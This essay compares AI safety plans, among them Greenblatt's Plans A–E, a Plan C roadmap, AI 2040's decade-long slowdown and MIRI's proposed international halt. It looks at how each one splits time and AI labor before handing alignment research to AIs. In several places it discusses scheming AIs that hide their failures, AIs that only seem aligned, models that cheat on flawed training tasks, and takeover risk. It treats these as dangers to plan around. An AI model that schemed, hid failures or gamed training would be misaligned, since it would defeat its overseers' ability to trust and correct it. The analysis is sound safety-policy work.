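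Skeptics of early delay point out that alignment researchers have already had years without capable systems. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and much of the theory they produced has had little influence on how companies align their models. This is some evidence against relying on theory alone, but the field was tiny then. An early pause now would also be different because researchers would keep the models they already have. *We're not ready*, an essay written before automated alignment researchers existed, argued that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the AIs of its time. It said the right approach could plausibly be decades of pauses, perhaps with small increases in capability between them.

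Pausing early could make a later pause harder. Bostrom warns that people might decide the first one was pointless and refuse to support another. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance very suddenly once it ended.

A single company also has to choose when to use its lead. If it is six months ahead and pauses for three months before research is automated, it will have only three months left afterward. An agreement that covered every leading developer could allow both an early pause and a late one, if political support lasted.

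Doing theoretical work early is partly insurance against AIs turning out to be bad at it. AIs working at 50 times human speed could do a year of human theoretical work in about a week. If they can do it well, an extra year of human theory beforehand saves only that week. If they can't, it saves a full year, which a company with a short lead wouldn't have. Even with a 90% chance that the AIs can do it well, the extra year would save about six weeks of later delay on average.

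Early work can also make later AI labor more useful. In the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one commenter recommends that researchers spend the time before automation on better oversight methods and on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as conceptual questions and policy. The commenter also suggests looking for problems that a few years of human work could put into a form where AI can speed up progress.

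For example, people might spend two years developing a reliable test of whether a model reports its mistakes honestly. Once they had it, thousands of agents could search for training methods that improve the score. In the simple model, the test would raise r for that problem, since labor could then do much of what had required time. A delay that gave people those two years could make automated research much more productive, even if the delay ended before the automated researchers arrived.

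## How existing plans divide time and labor

Most published plans for avoiding an AI takeover start from a guess about how much delay governments and companies will accept, and fit alignment research into that time. Greenblatt does this openly in his October 2025 plans, which he labels A to D from most to least political will.

Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work while capabilities advance slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety and then hands off quickly, perhaps with makeshift methods. Under Plan D, hardly anyone at the company is willing to slow down, so a small internal team uses a limited share of the chips to get safety research out of the AIs and prepare for a plausibly safe handoff.

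Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where almost nobody is trying and the priority is to build political will. He estimates that takeover risk ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He still thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most.

The table shows what could fit in each lead time, assuming AIs work 50 times faster than humans and training runs take three months.

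| Plan | Lead time | Thinking time for each AI, in human years | Training runs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 10 years | 500 | 40 |
| B | 1–3 years | 50–150 | 4–12 |
| C | 2–9 months | 8–38 | 0–3 |
| D | little or none | few or none | 0 |

The figures for Plans A and B are upper limits, since AIs this fast might exist for only part of the period. Under Plan C, even nine months would be too short for research that needed four full training runs, each designed using the results of the previous one.

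### A company with a few months

AI Futures Project published a detailed roadmap for Plan C as a supplement to *AI 2040*. It is a rough draft, written for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company goes through four phases.

| Phase | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | already under way | people get ready while AIs are too weak to transform safety research |
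| Mitigation and elicitation | AIs speed up the company's research labor about threefold | the company guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as it can from its AIs |
| Pause | AIs are capable enough to take over safety research, whether or not they are aligned | the company stops raising general capabilities and spends most of its lead making the AIs trustworthy |
| After handoff | people judge the AIs ready | the AIs run the research and use the remaining lead |

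An earlier plan, *planning for extreme ai risks*, uses the same threefold threshold. Before reaching it, an imaginary developer called Magma advances its capabilities aggressively and spends most of its safety resources on preparation, including getting ready to use AIs for safety research. After that, Magma chooses between automating further progress safely, seeking a long coordinated pause and shutting itself down.

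The roadmap puts the pause late because AI labor is more useful by then and researchers have a more relevant system to study. Finnveden and Bostrom give much the same reasons for a late pause.

Making the AIs even smarter before handoff probably wouldn't get more research done. Before letting the AIs go further, people would have to understand the work well enough to know it was correct, so the research could go only as fast as people understood it. Redwood Research also expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme, so the danger would grow.

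The roadmap has exceptions. A company might go further before handoff if:

- the AIs' abilities are holding up the research more than human understanding is
- it is confident that it can prevent scheming in somewhat more capable AIs, and it hasn't finished preparing for handoff
- it wants to do something other than hand off, such as use AI to enhance human intelligence, and needs more capable AIs for that
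- its safety team can't stop the rest of the company, as in Plan D

A company with an unusually long lead could also pause earlier and still have time for another pause at the handoff level. If its rivals make progress mainly by stealing its models, slowing down early shortens its lead only a little, because they slow down too.

The plan works badly if AIs are much worse at conceptual research than at engineering. The company pauses only once its AIs can do all the safety research that handoff requires. If conceptual skill comes late, AI may have sped up capabilities research enormously by then. Rivals with similar AIs would catch up faster, so the company would have less calendar time for its pause.

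The plan's prospects depend largely on making progress on handoff measurable. If researchers can rule out scheming, they can build tests of how the AIs behave and train the AIs to do better on them, keeping some tests back to check that the improvement is real. The training suits parallel labor, but building the tests could be most of the difficulty, and current models are poor at it.

AI labor can also directly increase the time available. AIs could help develop ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations of risk that make governments more willing to slow down. The company could use the extra time for training runs and human review.

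The roadmap says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan, because the company has so little time and so few resources for safety. It also predicts that real companies will do worse. They will probably raise capabilities past the point where they should pause, then delay handoff because people want to stay involved in work they can no longer follow.

One alternative is to speed up the humans by uploading their minds, which could then run as fast as AIs and judge hard-to-check work themselves. The roadmap's very tentative estimate for achieving this is three to five years from the arrival of fairly powerful AIs, even with huge amounts of AI labor and money, which is far too long for Plan C.

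### One month after handoff

A Plan C company has to save some of its lead for the AIs to use after handoff. Redwood Research's estimate of a better than 90% chance of success with about a month left, which Greenblatt wrote with a question mark, depends on several conditions:

- The AIs aren't scheming, and they work faithfully even on open-ended problems where nobody can check the results.
- They have good enough judgment to decide when to raise capabilities and when to work on safety.
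- They can buy more time as they go, for example by persuading governments to act or by giving rivals better safety methods.

The last condition means the whole job needn't fit into one month. If the AIs need three months to align their successors, they can start with one month and gain the other two as they work. If they can't gain any time, a month may be much too short.

The 90% also covers only what happens after a good handoff. Suppose a company has an even chance of producing AIs good enough for that handoff before its lead runs out, and fails otherwise. Its overall chance of success is about 45%. So someone can accept the one-month estimate and still expect Plan C to fail. A longer lead wouldn't always make up for a bad handoff, because badly prepared AIs could cause a catastrophe directly.

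Redwood Research expects nobody to know how much time the AIs will need, so developers will have to guess. A company with a four-month lead has three months to prepare for handoff if it saves one for afterward, but only one month if it saves three.

### A decade with human-level AIs

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a world in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. Companies raise capabilities gradually in the early 2030s, then stop at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

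The plan increases labor as well as time. While capabilities stand still, companies keep building chips, so the number of AIs keeps growing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* projects that tens of billions of researcher-years will go into alignment, more than 100,000 times the labor in Greenblatt's two-month estimate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the plan, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* why he still wants years for alignment research. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in one year. He doubts that humans alone could solve it even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking 100 times faster than people would need a few years.

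At 100 times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take exactly three months. Kokotajlo must therefore expect either a much longer chain of thought or a lot of waiting. Most of his reasons involve waiting:

- Misaligned AIs may hide their failures until it is too late, so researchers can't count on quick feedback.
- Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat training runs with a different design.
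- Safer designs may be less efficient. For example, AIs that reason in readable text are easier to check, but a design that abandons it might be five times as efficient.
- Companies that race one another leave flawed tasks in their training data, including some that a model can complete only by cheating.

AI labor could do much of the data cleaning, but it wouldn't shorten a repeated training run nearly as much. More chips would help supply the extra computing power that safer designs need. Kokotajlo says that if a method needs ten times as much computing power, a world that keeps building data centers could provide it after a year or two.

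The plan's alignment work has two stages. In the first, people improve the AIs through ordinary experiments until the AIs seem honest and researchers understand fairly well why. Kokotajlo is optimistic that this stage could take a couple of years with enough investment. In the second, the AIs do the deeper research, perhaps inventing new kinds of AI whose behavior people can prove things about. The first stage is much like the pause in Plan C, but would last years instead of months.

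Calendar time also helps with the conceptual work. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked how the AIs in the scenario became good at philosophy. One of the authors agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author's answer for Plan A was mostly that many people would have years of access to roughly human-level AIs and would hopefully make progress.

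Kokotajlo says countries can extend the pause if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. But Astral Codex Ten gives reasons not to plan on much more than a decade or two. International agreements tend to collapse, as the New START nuclear treaty did when Russia and the US fell out over Ukraine. A country might hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, which would take somewhat more than ten years by the plan's estimate. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may no longer need large data centers that inspectors can find.

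The plan puts the chance that governments follow it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

### A halt until alignment is solved

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes stopping much earlier and for longer. A coalition led by the US and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise runs down to a hundredth of that size. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

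The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. Without this restriction, the limit would soon stop working, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, ten years of research would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too few. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last a long time and that leaders can end early. One possible condition for lifting the halt is that the alignment field has spent years successfully solving problems. AI labor could help the field solve problems faster, but this condition would still take years to meet.

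Scher and colleagues concede that a short pause with automated alignment research might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, more capable ones would be riskier to build, and people may not be able to trust or control either kind. They therefore want to stop before AIs can automate AI research. People could keep using existing AI, so alignment researchers would still have some help.

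We may be close to that stopping point, or partly past it, since Claude already leads a substantial share of Anthropic's AI research and development. Scher and colleagues warn that once AIs can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones. They expect this to be more invasive than controlling training alone.

According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect Plan A to fail in its first stage. They think decision-makers will approve AIs that only seem aligned, so the huge AI workforce meant to solve the harder problems will be untrustworthy from the start. If they are right, extra AI labor won't help and may make things more dangerous.

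Kokotajlo objects to a full halt mainly because it might collapse, for example when a new president takes office, before anyone has made much progress. One reader of the plan suggested dismantling the chip industry as well. If the agreement then broke down, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time for a new agreement. AI Futures Project replied that this proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

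Readers also disagreed about what people would do with the extra decades. One wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment. One of the plan's authors replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years.

### How the plans compare

The table compares the plans. The entries for Plans B and D, and some in the last two columns, are inferences.

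| Plan | Time sought | Labor assumed | Step likely to be slowest | If alignment is more serial than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 1–3 years | many AI researchers, with government support | training runs and human review | the government seeks more time or accepts an early handoff |
| Plan C | 2–9 months | many AIs at about the level of top experts | people understanding the AIs' work | the lead runs out, and the company hands off anyway or lets rivals overtake it |
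| Plan D | little or none | a small team, with AIs on a limited share of chips | persuading the company to act | the work stays unfinished |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | about 10 years | up to billions of AIs at about the level of top experts | making the first AIs trustworthy | countries extend the pause, if their agreement lasts |
| International agreement | possibly decades | people, with help from existing AI | developing methods and showing over years that they work | the halt continues, if the agreement lasts |

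A wrong guess about how much serial work alignment needs is most dangerous in Plans C and D. Three years of unavoidable waiting would fit easily into *AI 2040* or the proposed halt, but not into nine months. If alignment needs only a few months, the longer plans would delay the benefits of more advanced AI by years, though governments could end the plans early.

The longer plans are harder to start, since no company can create an international agreement by itself. Preparing for Plan C therefore makes sense even for people who prefer Plan A. Better tests and methods for getting reliable research from AIs would be useful in both.

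Plan C is harder to combine with the proposed halt. A Plan C company keeps raising capabilities until its AIs can take over safety research, and by then those AIs can also automate AI development. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop companies before they build such AIs.
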